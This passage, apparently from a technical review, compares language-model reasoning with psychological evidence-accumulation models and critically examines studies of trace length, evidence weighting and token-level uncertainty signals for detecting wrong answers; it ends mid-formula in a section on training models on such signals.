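Gradual and sudden changes can also be parts of one model. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, built such a model of a language model's hidden state, meaning its final-layer activations at the end of each sentence. They collected about 9,800 traces from eight open models and described the movement of the hidden state from sentence to sentence with the equation

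dh = μ_Z(h) dt + B_Z(h) dW

Here h is the hidden state, μ is the drift and B scales the noise. Z is the current regime, which switches at random between a few possibilities, each with its own drift and noise. The hidden state moves continuously within a regime, but its drift and noise change abruptly when the regime switches.

The full hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so Carson and Reisizadeh reduced it to 40 dimensions, which captured about half of its variance. They chose four regimes using statistical criteria. On new traces, their four-regime model explained 68% of the variance in the next hidden state, compared with 51% for a single linear rule.

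In a separate comparison, the full model explained 74%. Removing the switches lowered this to 58%, and making the drift constant within each regime lowered it to 35%. The hidden state's drift therefore depends strongly on its current position, whereas the standard diffusion model has constant drift.

None of this shows that evidence accumulates towards an answer. The hidden state changes with the topic and wording of each sentence as well as with the preferred answer. Carson and Reisizadeh's model has no bound, and they didn't train it to predict final answers. They also discarded small changes between sentences as jitter, though a gradual process might consist of such changes. The traces were short, averaging about four sentence-to-sentence changes each, and came from older language models not specialised for long reasoning.

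The fit also transferred poorly between models. A version trained on Llama-2-70B's solutions to school mathematics problems explained 65% of the variance when Llama-2-70B answered a different benchmark, but only 48% when Mistral-7B answered the original problems.

Carson and Reisizadeh measured something like an answer by inserting misinformation into the reasoning of two language models and asking at each step whether the false claim was true. The probability of "true" usually stayed near 0 or moved sharply to near 1. A three-regime version of their statistical model predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama-2-70B would end up accepting the claim. But probabilities exaggerate abruptness, and the researchers also introduced the misinformation suddenly.

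### Which accumulation models remain

The measurements are the clearest evidence against a drift-diffusion process with steady drift, small steps and a single path to the bound. Such a process wouldn't normally produce one gain in probability several times larger than any other, and it doesn't explain why separate traces pass through the same intermediate guesses.

The model could still be accumulating evidence in large, uneven pieces. Most sentences would add almost nothing, while one that completes a calculation might add enough to reach the bound. This is hard to distinguish from responding only to a decisive result. If two sentences each moderately support the same answer, both should raise its log-odds if the model accumulates evidence, but neither should change them much if it responds only to a decisive result.

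A running total of evidence that reinforces itself could also stay nearly flat and then rise steeply, but the reinforcement would have to be very fast. Even if the total doubles with every sentence, when two answers start almost equal, the largest gain in probability from one sentence is at most about 1.4 times the second largest.

Traces with mid-guesses fit Ratcliff and Rouder's suggestion that slow decisions involve several attempts. The average mid-guess probability of 0.69 corresponds to log-odds of only 0.8, so the model may continue because no answer has reached the bound. This explanation applies only to mid-guesses that are candidate answers, not to intermediate results such as gemma's 21.

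Forced answers may also be a poor measure of what the model has settled on. At 90 points where a forced answer was correct, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence stating falsely that the model had made an error and that a different answer was correct. Forced answers immediately afterwards were correct only 32.2% of the time, and most repeated the inserted answer. But when the model could continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. If forced answers reflected only a total that had already reached its bound, one false sentence shouldn't have reversed most of them. They must depend partly on the latest sentence, so a sudden change in a forced answer may show only that the model has just written down a result.

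## Do models weigh evidence and spend time as accumulators do?

Nobody knows how much evidence a sentence of reasoning carries, so forced answers can't show whether a model gives each piece of evidence the right weight. Psychologists avoid this problem by supplying the evidence themselves, in pieces of known strength, and calculating how much each piece affected the choice. Two research groups have given language models such tasks. Others have compared the length of reasoning traces with human response times, since accumulation models also predict how long a decision takes.

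### Counting letters

Xue and colleagues had models judge which of two target letters was more frequent, showing them one letter per turn of a conversation. A standard sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one and 18 of the other. The model could not answer until it had seen the last letter, and then it either answered immediately or wrote out its reasoning first.

A running total solves the task if it rises by 1 for one letter and falls by 1 for the other, so every letter should count equally. To find out how much each position actually counted, Xue and colleagues fitted a regression:

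y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + error

Here y is the difference between the model's final scores for the two answers, which is effectively their log-odds. Each x is +1 or −1, depending on which target letter appeared at that position, and the weight w is how much that letter moved the log-odds. Equal weights suggest perfect accumulation, larger late weights suggest a leak, and larger early weights suggest a total that reinforces itself.

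When the seven models answered directly, their average weights were strongly skewed towards the last letters. The first letter had a small extra weight, and most of the sequence had little weight. The models' probabilities scored worse than giving each letter 50% in all but the two conditions with the largest proportional difference between the counts.

A leaky accumulator would explain the large late weights but not the small peak at the beginning. The models' direct answers also got worse as sequences got longer, which is hard to reconcile with accumulation. Xue and colleagues kept the proportions at roughly 55 to 45, so the more frequent letter led by 2 in a sequence of 20 letters and by 6 in a sequence of 60. If a running total picks up some noise at each letter, longer sequences should be easier, because the lead grows in proportion to length and the noise only with its square root.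 With a strong leak, length should make little difference.

A simpler explanation is that the models never formed a running total. A language model can use all the earlier letters when it answers, so it doesn't need to keep a count. In the four models whose attention the researchers could measure, attention during the direct answer peaked on the last letter and, less strongly, on the first, much like the weights.

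Thinking before answering improved the scores at every length and made the weights nearly equal. The models' attention to the original letters when answering hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from consulting them more evenly at that point. In transcripts that Xue and colleagues chose as illustrations, the models went back through the letters, wrote down intermediate counts and sometimes checked them. The final answers drew partly on these written counts. The researchers can't rule out that a count already existed before the thinking began.

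An accumulator should give every letter equal weight, but so should any correct method of counting. The length of the thinking helps to distinguish the two. In every model, it grew markedly with the number of letters, and it shrank only a little as the difference between the counts increased. A model that stopped once one letter led by 5 would review about 25 letters on average when the target proportions differ by 5 percentage points, and 19 when they differ by 20. This modest effect of difficulty fits what Xue and colleagues found. But the averages would be much the same for sequences of 40 and 60 letters, which doesn't fit their results. The models seem to have counted every letter, as instructed.

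In a further experiment, the models played ten games of 20 letters within one conversation. They answered without thinking, could stop early, and learned after each game whether they had been right. Over the ten games, they gave less probability to the correct answer but became more confident on average, and they gave more weight to the last letter. If their confidence reflected accumulated evidence, it should have risen only when the evidence or their use of it improved. The longer conversation may have contributed to the decline, since a smaller share of the models' attention went to the current game. All seven models use at most 12 billion parameters per token, so larger models might count better without thinking.

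### Choosing which button to press

In the letter task, the models could not choose which evidence they saw. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a game in which players choose their evidence by pressing buttons. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, the other three light up red 50% of the time, and all of them otherwise light up green. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked at random, and then names the one most likely to light up red.

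In Wald's terms, a red light adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, to the evidence that the pressed button is special. A green light subtracts 1.61, so one green outweighs two reds. The best strategy is always to press the available button most likely so far to be special, and to name the most likely button at the end. This succeeds in 67.8% of games. Of 50 people recruited, 46 completed all 100 games, and they succeeded in about 61% of them. The best language models did about as well.

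Guiomar and colleagues separated two sources of failure by calculating how often an ideal decision-maker would have succeeded with each player's observations. The gap between the best possible score and this ideal decision-maker's score is the sampling loss, caused by pressing uninformative buttons. The player's further shortfall is the inference loss, caused by drawing the wrong conclusion from the lights. People lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference, whereas models with extended reasoning lost 5.1 through sampling and 2.9 through inference. Extended reasoning reduced the inference loss by an average of 10.9 points, but the sampling loss by only 3.0, in the eight models tested with and without it.

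The researchers then fitted a model of how each player uses evidence. In this model, the player adds up the changes in the log-probability of each button, but gives the change from round u a weight that depends on a memory parameter, β. After t rounds, the weights are

- e^(−β(t − u)) if β is positive, which makes the player forgetful
- 1 if β is zero, which is perfect accumulation
- e^(β(u − 1)) if β is negative, which makes the player stubborn

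With β = 0.2, evidence from five rounds ago counts for 37% of its original value, which matches the pattern of weights in a leaky accumulator. With β = −0.2, the first round counts in full and the sixth for only 37%, which matches the pattern in an accumulator that reinforces itself.

The most successful players had β close to zero, and extended reasoning usually moved language models' β towards zero. A second parameter, which sets how consistently the player names the leading button, mattered at least as much and alone accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss across language models. If the final choice is nearly random, weighing the evidence evenly helps little and β is hard to estimate.

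For all 38 players and conditions, the fitted model predicted new choices better than a baseline that used only how often each player chose each button. Because that baseline ignores the lights, this shows only that the choices depended on the evidence. A β of zero means that the player follows Bayes' rule, so a language model that lists the results in its trace and calculates the probabilities would also have a β of zero. The traces that Guiomar and colleagues examined suggest that the models did combine the evidence explicitly in this way.

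The researchers also looked for the accumulated evidence in gpt-oss-20b's activations. In one game, the evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring button A around round 11. With high reasoning effort, the model's activations moved away from their typical pattern for C at round 12 and settled on the pattern for A at round 14. With low effort, they stayed near the pattern for C, as the fitted stubborn memory predicted. This is only one example, and the researchers measured activations at the end of each round's reasoning, when the model may already have named a button in its trace.

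### Trace length as response time

The button game fixed the number of rounds in advance, so it tested how models weigh evidence but not whether they decide once the evidence reaches a bound. For people, the evidence for a bound comes largely from response times. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports that trace length can serve as a similar measure for models, which produce longer traces on the questions and kinds of task that take people longer. For DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between trace length and human response time was 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across seven tasks.

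An accumulator would take longer on harder questions, but so would a model following a written procedure that takes more steps on those questions. The two explanations differ in their other predictions.

| Change | Accumulation to a bound | Carrying out a written procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker evidence | Longer traces | Little change, apart from extra checking |
| More items to examine | Little change if the bound comes first | Longer traces |
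| Pressure to answer sooner | Lower bound, so shorter traces and more errors | Skipped steps, so shorter traces and more errors |
| Right and wrong attempts at one question | Equally long if drift and starting point stay the same | Longer if the error adds steps, shorter if it omits them |

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tried to apply pressure through the low, medium and high effort settings of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The correlation across six tasks stayed at about 0.89 at every setting, and Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its reasoning over different problems. But the settings barely changed the length of the traces, and made almost no difference on arithmetic, so the experiment shows little about what happens when a model spends less time. The statistical comparison between settings was also inconclusive, with Bayes factors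 of about 0.4, and the correlation rests on only six points, one per task.

Their arithmetic results are more informative. They compared easier and harder problems in several ways, such as one-digit against two-digit problems, and the harder ones had longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. People take longer over sums that require carrying when the sums are written in digits, but not reliably when they are written in words. The larger model showed the same difference. This is evidence against models writing a standard amount of text whatever the problem. It doesn't favour accumulation over a written procedure, because a procedure would also need more steps to add more digits.

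Visual search gives a clearer test of the effect of adding items. People find a red T among black Ts in about the same time however many letters there are. They take longer to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts as letters are added, usually explained by psychologists as the result of people inspecting items more or less one at a time. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, gave such displays to models that can process images and counted their reasoning tokens. GPT-5.5 used about 5 extra tokens per added letter in the difficult search when the target was present, and almost no extra tokens in the easy search. Its average token use correlated with human response times across 16 conditions, with a coefficient of 0.73.

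People spend much longer per added letter when the target is absent, because they have to check more of the display before they can say no. In the coloured displays, GPT-5.5 did the reverse, using 5.0 tokens per letter when the target was present and 2.9 when it was absent. Wick interprets this as a difference in how models search. But when the task was to find a black T among black Ls, GPT-5.5 followed the human pattern, using 12.5 tokens per letter when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present, so the reversal may depend on the display. Token counts can measure effort only when the model writes out its work, and Claude Opus 4.8 used only three or four tokens per trial in that task and was always right.

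None of these three studies compared the full distributions of trace lengths and response times, which would be a stronger test of accumulation. Hu and Wang couldn't compare distributions for individual questions, because they always took the most probable token and so had only one trace per question and setting.

### Long attempts that fail

The correlation with human response times mostly reflects differences in difficulty between questions. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, instead used data released by de Varda and colleagues to test whether successful attempts at a problem take longer than failed attempts at the same problem. The main task was H-ARC, visual puzzles in which people work out a rule from examples and apply it to a grid.

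On a given puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones. For language models, the failed attempts were longer, and the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half that of people. Estimates for a set of intuitive reasoning questions showed the same pattern, though the human difference was too small to be certain. On a third task, about relations between items, models' successful attempts were longer, as people's were, when Wang analysed models separately, but their failed attempts were longer when Wang analysed people and models together on the questions they shared. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task.

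People's failed attempts may be shorter because some people give up. Among failed attempts at the puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Adjusting for the number of changes roughly halved the difference between successful and failed attempts. The standard diffusion model doesn't allow for giving up, because every decision ends in one of two answers. Turing's codebreakers had a rule for when to give up, and a model of these puzzles would need one too.

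An accumulator can also take longer when it fails, as the models do, if its drift varies between trials, as in Ratcliff and McKoon's mixture of easy and hard trials. Wang's analysis adjusts for the average difficulty of each problem and the average length of each model's traces. But it has only one attempt per model and problem, so it compares different models on the same problem. It therefore can't adjust for a model finding a particular problem unusually hard, which will tend to make that model both write more and fail. Having one model attempt the same problem many times would be a sharper test.

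Compared with correct traces of similar length, failed traces on the puzzles also contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually", while those on the relational task contained more repetition, which lengthens a trace without adding evidence. DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace, also produced longer outputs when it was wrong on the relational task. Failed outputs can therefore be longer without a special process of deliberation. A model that hasn't found a solution may keep writing until it produces some answer.

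Long deliberation can fail in an accumulator too, if the drift points to the wrong answer. With a drift of −1 and noise of 1, moving the bounds from 1 to 2 raises the error rate from 88% to 98%. *Thinking in Vain* applies this idea to people. In its experiment, 151 participants judged which of two groups a person belonged to, given the sizes of the groups and a description that fitted a stereotype. Most gave the description far too much weight. A model in which both kinds of information set the drift predicted that extra caution would help little. In a separate analysis of 2,428 people, thinking longer didn't help those with a strong bias correct substantially more errors.

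Language models' errors also look systematic. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning, eight times per problem, on five benchmarks, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. On difficult science questions with four options, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. Answers picked at random from the three wrong options would match about 33% of the time. Reasoning increased the match rate in all ten comparisons.

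In accumulation terms, this suggests a drift or starting point that favours one wrong answer. A consistent misreading of the question would produce the same pattern without any accumulation. Either way, more reasoning of the same kind may only strengthen the error. The trace won't necessarily be long, because strong drift reaches a bound quickly even when it is towards a wrong answer.

### Trace length as a warning sign

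If slow decisions are less reliable, trace length should help identify wrong answers. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, using six reasoning models and ten datasets and treating a longer trace as a sign of lower confidence. On average, the AUROC of trace length was within two or three percentage points of that of the model's stated confidence. The signal persisted after they accounted for problem difficulty and for a length bias that one training method introduces.

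Devic and colleagues also put trace length and stated confidence on the same scale and added them. For the four larger models, the sum was the best measure in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Accumulation could explain this, because models may give time the wrong weight when they state their confidence, as people did in the experiment of Calder-Travis and colleagues. But combining almost any two imperfect measures produces a better one. For example, if each has an AUROC of 0.70 and their errors are independent and normally distributed, their sum has an AUROC of 0.77.

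Accumulation also doesn't explain why counting certain words is a good way to measure uncertainty. Devic and colleagues found that the number of high-entropy "forking" tokens, such as "maybe" and "wait", measured uncertainty well and correlated closely with trace length. Even counting only the token with the highest average entropy worked well. Length may be useful because uncertain models produce more of these words, or the words may be useful because long traces contain more of them.

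Researchers disagree about whether the signal depends on reasoning training. Devic and colleagues found that trace length was informative in reasoning models but not in their base models, and they attribute the difference to training. Althoubi reproduced their results for multiple-choice questions, but on open-ended mathematics, output length predicted correctness about equally well with Qwen3's reasoning switched on or off. The highest AUROC in the experiments, 0.965 on one benchmark, came from a model without reasoning training.

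Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the format of the answers. A model with its reasoning mode off may still write out its working for an open-ended problem, but can answer a multiple-choice question in a few words. Length would then be informative whenever the output includes the working, which fits the finding that DeepSeek-V3's outputs are longer when it fails.

Trace length is also too imprecise to determine whether a particular answer is right. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the distributions overlapped substantially. Models differ in how much they usually write, so a length threshold that suits one may not suit another. *SELFDOUBT* describes both trace length and stated confidence as inconsistent across models.

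### Does lower effort lower the bound?

Accumulation predicts that time pressure lowers the bound and leaves the drift unchanged. Comparing the final accuracy of short and long traces can't test this, because accuracy depends on both the bound and the drift. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) therefore compared runs of the same question after the same number of tokens, forcing an answer from any unfinished run.

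When the gpt-oss models completed their reasoning at low or medium effort, their answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than when high-effort reasoning was cut off at the same length. Accumulation predicts some advantage for completed reasoning, because a completed run stops when its evidence is strong, while a cut-off run stops at an arbitrary moment. In an accumulator with drift, noise and bound all equal to 1, completed decisions are right 88% of the time. If a separate run without bounds is stopped after the average decision time, its leading answer is right about 81% of the time. The gap in the experiment may be larger partly because completed reasoning usually contains a written conclusion, which the model can repeat when forced to answer.

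At 512 tokens, most of the advantage of lower effort came from questions where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run hadn't. When both were still running, the differences in accuracy were small, mixed and statistically indistinguishable from zero. High effort could also be more accurate when the models had time to finish. This pattern is close to what a lower bound with unchanged drift would produce, and it resembles the effect of telling Ratcliff and McKoon's student participants to respond quickly.

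Shorter reasoning at lower effort isn't proof of a bound, since the setting may simply make a model write its conclusion sooner. The setting also changes the text from the start, as a classifier could identify the effort level from the first 64 tokens with 70% accuracy. On these exam questions, effort had a large effect on length, unlike in Hu and Wang's experiment. In 13.5% to 73.7% of pairs, depending on the model, benchmark and setting, the lower-effort run had finished by 512 tokens while the high-effort run was still going.

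Instructions affected Qwen3-14B differently. When Carlon and colleagues told it to reason concisely and give priority to an early usable answer, its accuracy at 512 tokens on one benchmark rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Accuracy was still 2.7 points higher among pairs in which both runs were unfinished, so the instruction seems to have changed the reasoning as well as when it stopped. In a diffusion model, that would require higher drift as well as a lower bound. Stating a specific token limit had little effect. As the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens on the science questions, the median trace grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

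The final probabilities don't fit well with a low bound on genuine evidence. After completing low- or medium-effort reasoning, gpt-oss gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of cases. That corresponds to log-odds of more than 9 against the correct answer, about three times the bound in the coin example. If the log-odds measured evidence in Wald's sense, such errors should occur on fewer than 1 in 10,000 questions.

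## Do token-level uncertainty profiles pick out wrong answers?

Unlike trace length, which is one number per trace, a model's next-token probabilities give a measure of uncertainty at every position. Two groups of researchers trained classifiers on these measurements to predict whether an answer would be wrong, and most of the classifiers beat chance. It is less clear whether they use changes in uncertainty over the trace, because average uncertainty may be enough.

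### Thirty numbers from one trace

Grünefeld and colleagues compute the three measures described earlier (entropy, p(1 − p) and the gradient-based estimate) for both the next token (trace uncertainty) and the final answer (answer uncertainty), which gives six series of values per trace. To measure answer uncertainty, they take the model's final answer and calculate, at each position in the trace, how uncertain the model would be about that answer if it came next.

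Five features summarise each series. Three are averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace. The fourth is the slope of a straight line fitted to the series, and the fifth is r², which is close to 1 when the values lie near that line. Grünefeld and colleagues call the resulting 30 numbers an uncertainty trace profile. They trained a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, on traces marked right or wrong, and tested it on traces not used in training. They trained a separate classifier for each combination of model and dataset.

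The five models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, answered school mathematics questions (GSM8K) and small logic problems written with unusual words (ProntoQA). The comparison method was Self-Certainty, a published score that averages over the whole trace how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. The table shows the AUROC of each method.

| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
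| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profiles picked out wrong answers fairly well on school mathematics, although for Qwen 3 they only tied with Self-Certainty. On the logic problems, the classifiers for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 were close to chance. Qwen 2.5 had the best result on mathematics and the worst on logic, so success on one kind of question doesn't predict success on another.

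The largest improvement over Self-Certainty, which the paper gives as 59%, comes from Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, where Self-Certainty did no better than a coin toss. The formula suggests why it can be a weak baseline. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the score at one position is

−(1/V) Σ ln(V × p)

The score weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including the tens of thousands that the model would never choose. Suppose a model with 50,000 tokens spreads 5% of its probability evenly over the improbable ones. The score is 3.00 whether the other 95% is on a single token or split equally between two, although the next token is less certain in the second case.

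Grünefeld and colleagues also compare their result for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K with a published AUROC of 0.702 from a method that analyses the model's internal computation. They mention DeepConf, which uses a model's confidence to discard weak traces during or after generation, but didn't test their method against it.

### Level or shape?

Eighteen of the 30 features are averages. In all five models, wrong traces had higher average uncertainty than right ones on most measures, at the beginning, middle and end. A classifier that used only the averages might therefore do nearly as well as one that used the full profile, but the paper doesn't report one.

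It does report that slope and r² receive a larger share of the classifier's weights as more of the trace becomes available. This doesn't show that they add information. When a series falls in a straight line, its slope follows from the early and late averages, and a logistic regression can shift weight between overlapping features with little effect on its predictions. The same total fall over twice as many tokens also gives half the slope, so a slope measured per token depends on length, which already predicts errors on its own.

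The paper isn't consistent about which shape indicates an error. According to the abstract, uncertainty falls more steeply and less linearly in correct traces. The detailed results mostly match this on steepness, but correct traces are more linear in Llama 3.1 and less linear in the reasoning models. The discussion instead associates a steeper and more linear slope with wrong traces. Thoria and colleagues state that the level of uncertainty predicts errors better than its shape, contrary to Zhao's claim, but all their features are averages or maximums, so they had no shape features to compare.

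Trace uncertainty was more useful than answer uncertainty for picking out wrong answers. On GSM8K, classifiers that used only trace uncertainty had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for those using only answer uncertainty. Adding answer uncertainty to trace uncertainty raised the AUROC by at most 0.02. If the profiles worked because they tracked accumulated evidence, we would expect answer uncertainty to be more useful, since it is the closer counterpart of that evidence. The way answer uncertainty is measured may partly explain the result, because it is based on the answer's probability at points where the model would not normally give an answer, such as the middle of a sentence.

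The gradient-based measure was higher for the reasoning in wrong traces than in correct ones, but lower for the final answer. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this as a model taking poorly supported steps towards a wrong answer that nevertheless resembles its training data. But the gradient of a probability shrinks as the probability approaches zero, so a low value for the final answer may mean only that the model gave the answer a low probability at that point.

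The classifiers also worked on unfinished traces, with an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K by the 300th token. The main use would be to stop a bad attempt early and try again. Only trace uncertainty could be used for this in practice, because answer uncertainty requires the final answer. But Grünefeld and colleagues don't give the lengths of their traces, and a model that writes briefly may have nearly finished a school mathematics problem after 300 tokens.

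Both this study and the one by Thoria and colleagues used one trace per question, so their classifiers may detect hard questions rather than failing attempts. That would still help a user decide which answers to check, but it wouldn't help choose between two attempts at the same question. Sampling many traces per question and comparing the right and wrong ones within each question could show whether the classifiers detect more than difficulty.

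### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

Thoria and colleagues investigated how much of a trace a detector needs. They measured five signals at each token:

- the entropy
- the gap between the two highest probabilities
- −ln of the highest probability
- the number of tokens needed to reach a total probability of 90%
- the share of leading candidates that are nearly tied with the top one

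They computed the average and maximum of each signal over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and over the full trace. For each window, they used a logistic regression to predict failure from these ten numbers and scored it by PR-AUC.

In some cases an early window did better than the full trace. For Gemma 4 31B on LiveCodeBench programming problems, the PR-AUC was 0.430 using the first 256 tokens but only 0.374 using the full trace. Thoria and colleagues call this committed failure, and propose that the model settles on a wrong path early, so later tokens add only noise. In other cases the full trace was best. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, the full trace had a PR-AUC of 0.82, about 0.06 higher than the first 128 tokens. They call this persistent uncertainty, and propose that the model never settles on a path.

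They labeled 14 of 23 configurations as committed and the other nine as persistent. Each configuration pairs a model with all or part of a dataset. The labels apply to a configuration as a whole and don't show how any single trace failed.

The paper calls the best early window the commitment point, but the researchers didn't check which answer the model preferred then, so this isn't commitment as defined earlier. Averaging alone can also make an early window separate right from wrong traces better than the full trace does. Suppose wrong traces have an entropy 0.1 higher than right ones over the first 256 tokens and the same entropy over the next 1,000. The difference in average entropy is 0.1 for the early window but only 0.02 for the full trace, so the early window will usually separate them better. This could happen even if the model was still undecided at token 256. Forcing the model to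 answer at that point would show whether it had committed.

### How strong are the statistics?

Thoria and colleagues called a configuration committed only if its PR-AUC was higher in the best early window than in the full trace. All 14 committed configurations therefore showed this gain, and the reported sign test (p = 0.00006, the chance of 14 heads in 14 fair coin tosses) could not have come out any other way.

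The nine persistent configurations could in principle provide a fairer test, because the paper predicts that no early window will beat the full trace in them. In three, an early window did slightly better, which the paper counts against its prediction but considers too small to matter. Its detailed results include larger exceptions. For example, Qwen3.5-9B on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) is labelled persistent, but its first 400 tokens beat the full trace by 0.029 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.16). The data are too noisy to assign such a configuration to either group.

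The pooled gain across the committed configurations was only 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020). Pooling gives more weight to precise estimates, and judging by the published intervals, about 70% of the weight went to GPT-4o on the science questions, where the gain was 0.005. Without that configuration, the pooled gain would be about 0.03.

Choosing the best window could produce a gain of nearly that size. Suppose there are four early windows, none better than the full trace. If each estimated gain has a standard error of 0.03, which is typical of these configurations, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best window will show an average gain of about 0.022. Keeping only configurations with positive gains raises that average further. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the window on half the questions and measuring the gain on the other half.

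Some individual results look stronger. The interval for Gemma on LiveCodeBench runs from 0.015 to 0.105, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a gain of 0.060 on MATH-500, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.132. These intervals also don't account for the choice of window.

The 23 configurations exclude some of the method's failures. Thoria and colleagues left out cases with an AUROC below 0.55 if the failure rate was also below 15% or above 60%. Two of these had AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43, worse than chance. They also left out all four models' results on law school admission questions, which they describe as outside the study's scope.

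### Text after the answer

Text that a model writes after giving its answer, for example to repeat or explain it, can distort the detector. A model can usually repeat an answer with little uncertainty, so the average uncertainty falls as this text gets longer, even though the reasoning hasn't changed. Failing traces also tend to be longer, so a detector may respond to length instead of uncertainty. Thoria and colleagues therefore removed everything after the marker that introduces the final answer.

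Removing the text after the answer from the confidence score made a large difference in one practical test. Of 196 science questions, the 20% on which Gemma 4 was most confident, based on one trace, were allowed to skip further checking. The majority answer among 15 samples was wrong on 20 of the 196 questions. Seven of those 20 were skipped when the score included text after the answer, and none were skipped when it didn't.

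Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, tested whether other detectors depend on the announced answer. One test replaced the final answer with the correct one, and the other deleted the steps that announced the answer. Both left the rest of the reasoning unchanged, so a detector that assesses reasoning should still work. Across five models and four benchmarks, the performance of several detectors changed substantially. These detectors compare the text of sampled traces and don't use token probabilities, so the result is a reason to check uncertainty profiles for the same dependence, but not evidence that they have it.

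Removing the text after the marker leaves two problems. A reasoning model may state its answer several times before the marker, and the length of the reasoning still affects some features. The maximum entropy, for example, tends to be higher in a longer trace because it contains more tokens. An early window of fixed size avoids this length effect, which is a good reason to use one even if committed failure turns out not to exist.

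Grünefeld and colleagues used different rules for different models to separate the trace from the answer. For models without a marked reasoning section, they treated everything after the last paragraph break as the answer. If such a model gave its answer and then explained it in a new paragraph, this rule would have counted the answer as part of the trace.

### The worst step and the average token

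Averaging can also hide a single bad step. Suppose a trace has 50 steps, 49 with a confidence of 0.95 and one with 0.20. Its average is 0.935, which is higher than the average for a trace with 0.93 at every step, even though one wrong step can make the final answer wrong.

*Mind the Gap*, presented at ICML 2026, proposes a detector for such cases. It looks for the largest sudden fall in support from one step to the next, which the paper calls an Evidence Drop. The method needs no training and also indicates where the error may be. On GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, it was better than whole-sequence averages at choosing which answers to accept.

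An Evidence Drop measures the support for one step, not, as its name suggests, a fall in the accumulated evidence for an answer. In the simplest accumulation model, a temporary fall is only noise, so the largest drop shouldn't help predict errors once the end point and duration are known. Any test of this must control for length, because a longer trace has more chances for a large drop.

TokUR, a method from *Token-Level Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), averages a different kind of uncertainty. It adds small random changes to a model's attention weights and computes the next-token distribution five times, with different changes each time. It then subtracts the average entropy of the five distributions from the entropy of the average distribution. The difference, called epistemic uncertainty, is large when the altered models disagree.

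For example, suppose one altered model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The averaged distribution is even and has an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate distribution has about 0.47 bits, so the epistemic uncertainty is about 0.53 bits. If both models gave the tokens equal probabilities, the epistemic uncertainty would be zero, because their predictions would be the same even though either token could come next. Using epistemic uncertainty could therefore help ignore harmless choices of wording.

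Zhang and colleagues average epistemic uncertainty over all tokens, so TokUR doesn't use the trajectory. The table compares TokUR's AUROC with that of ordinary average entropy.

| Dataset | Llama 3.2 1B, entropy | Llama 3.2 1B, TokUR | Llama 3.1 8B, entropy | Llama 3.1 8B, TokUR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.733 | 0.745 |
| MATH-500 | 0.571 | 0.616 | 0.580 | 0.609 |
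| DeepScaleR (difficult mathematics) | 0.561 | 0.621 | 0.559 | 0.574 |

Grünefeld and colleagues tested the same two Llama models on GSM8K, where the full profiles had AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.783. The 30 features therefore scored only 0.03 to 0.05 higher than average entropy, a single number that needs no training on labelled answers. This comparison is approximate because the two groups generated and marked their traces separately, but it gives a better idea of what the profile adds than the comparison with Self-Certainty does.

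### Would training on the signal spoil it?

If developers rewarded models for uncertainty patterns that accompany right answers, models might learn to produce those patterns in wrong answers too. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, use such a reward. They found that token entropy fell more often and more sharply in right traces than in wrong ones on problems from a mathematics competition (AIME 2024). They then gave models a bonus for

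sum of entropy drops / ln(trace length + 1)

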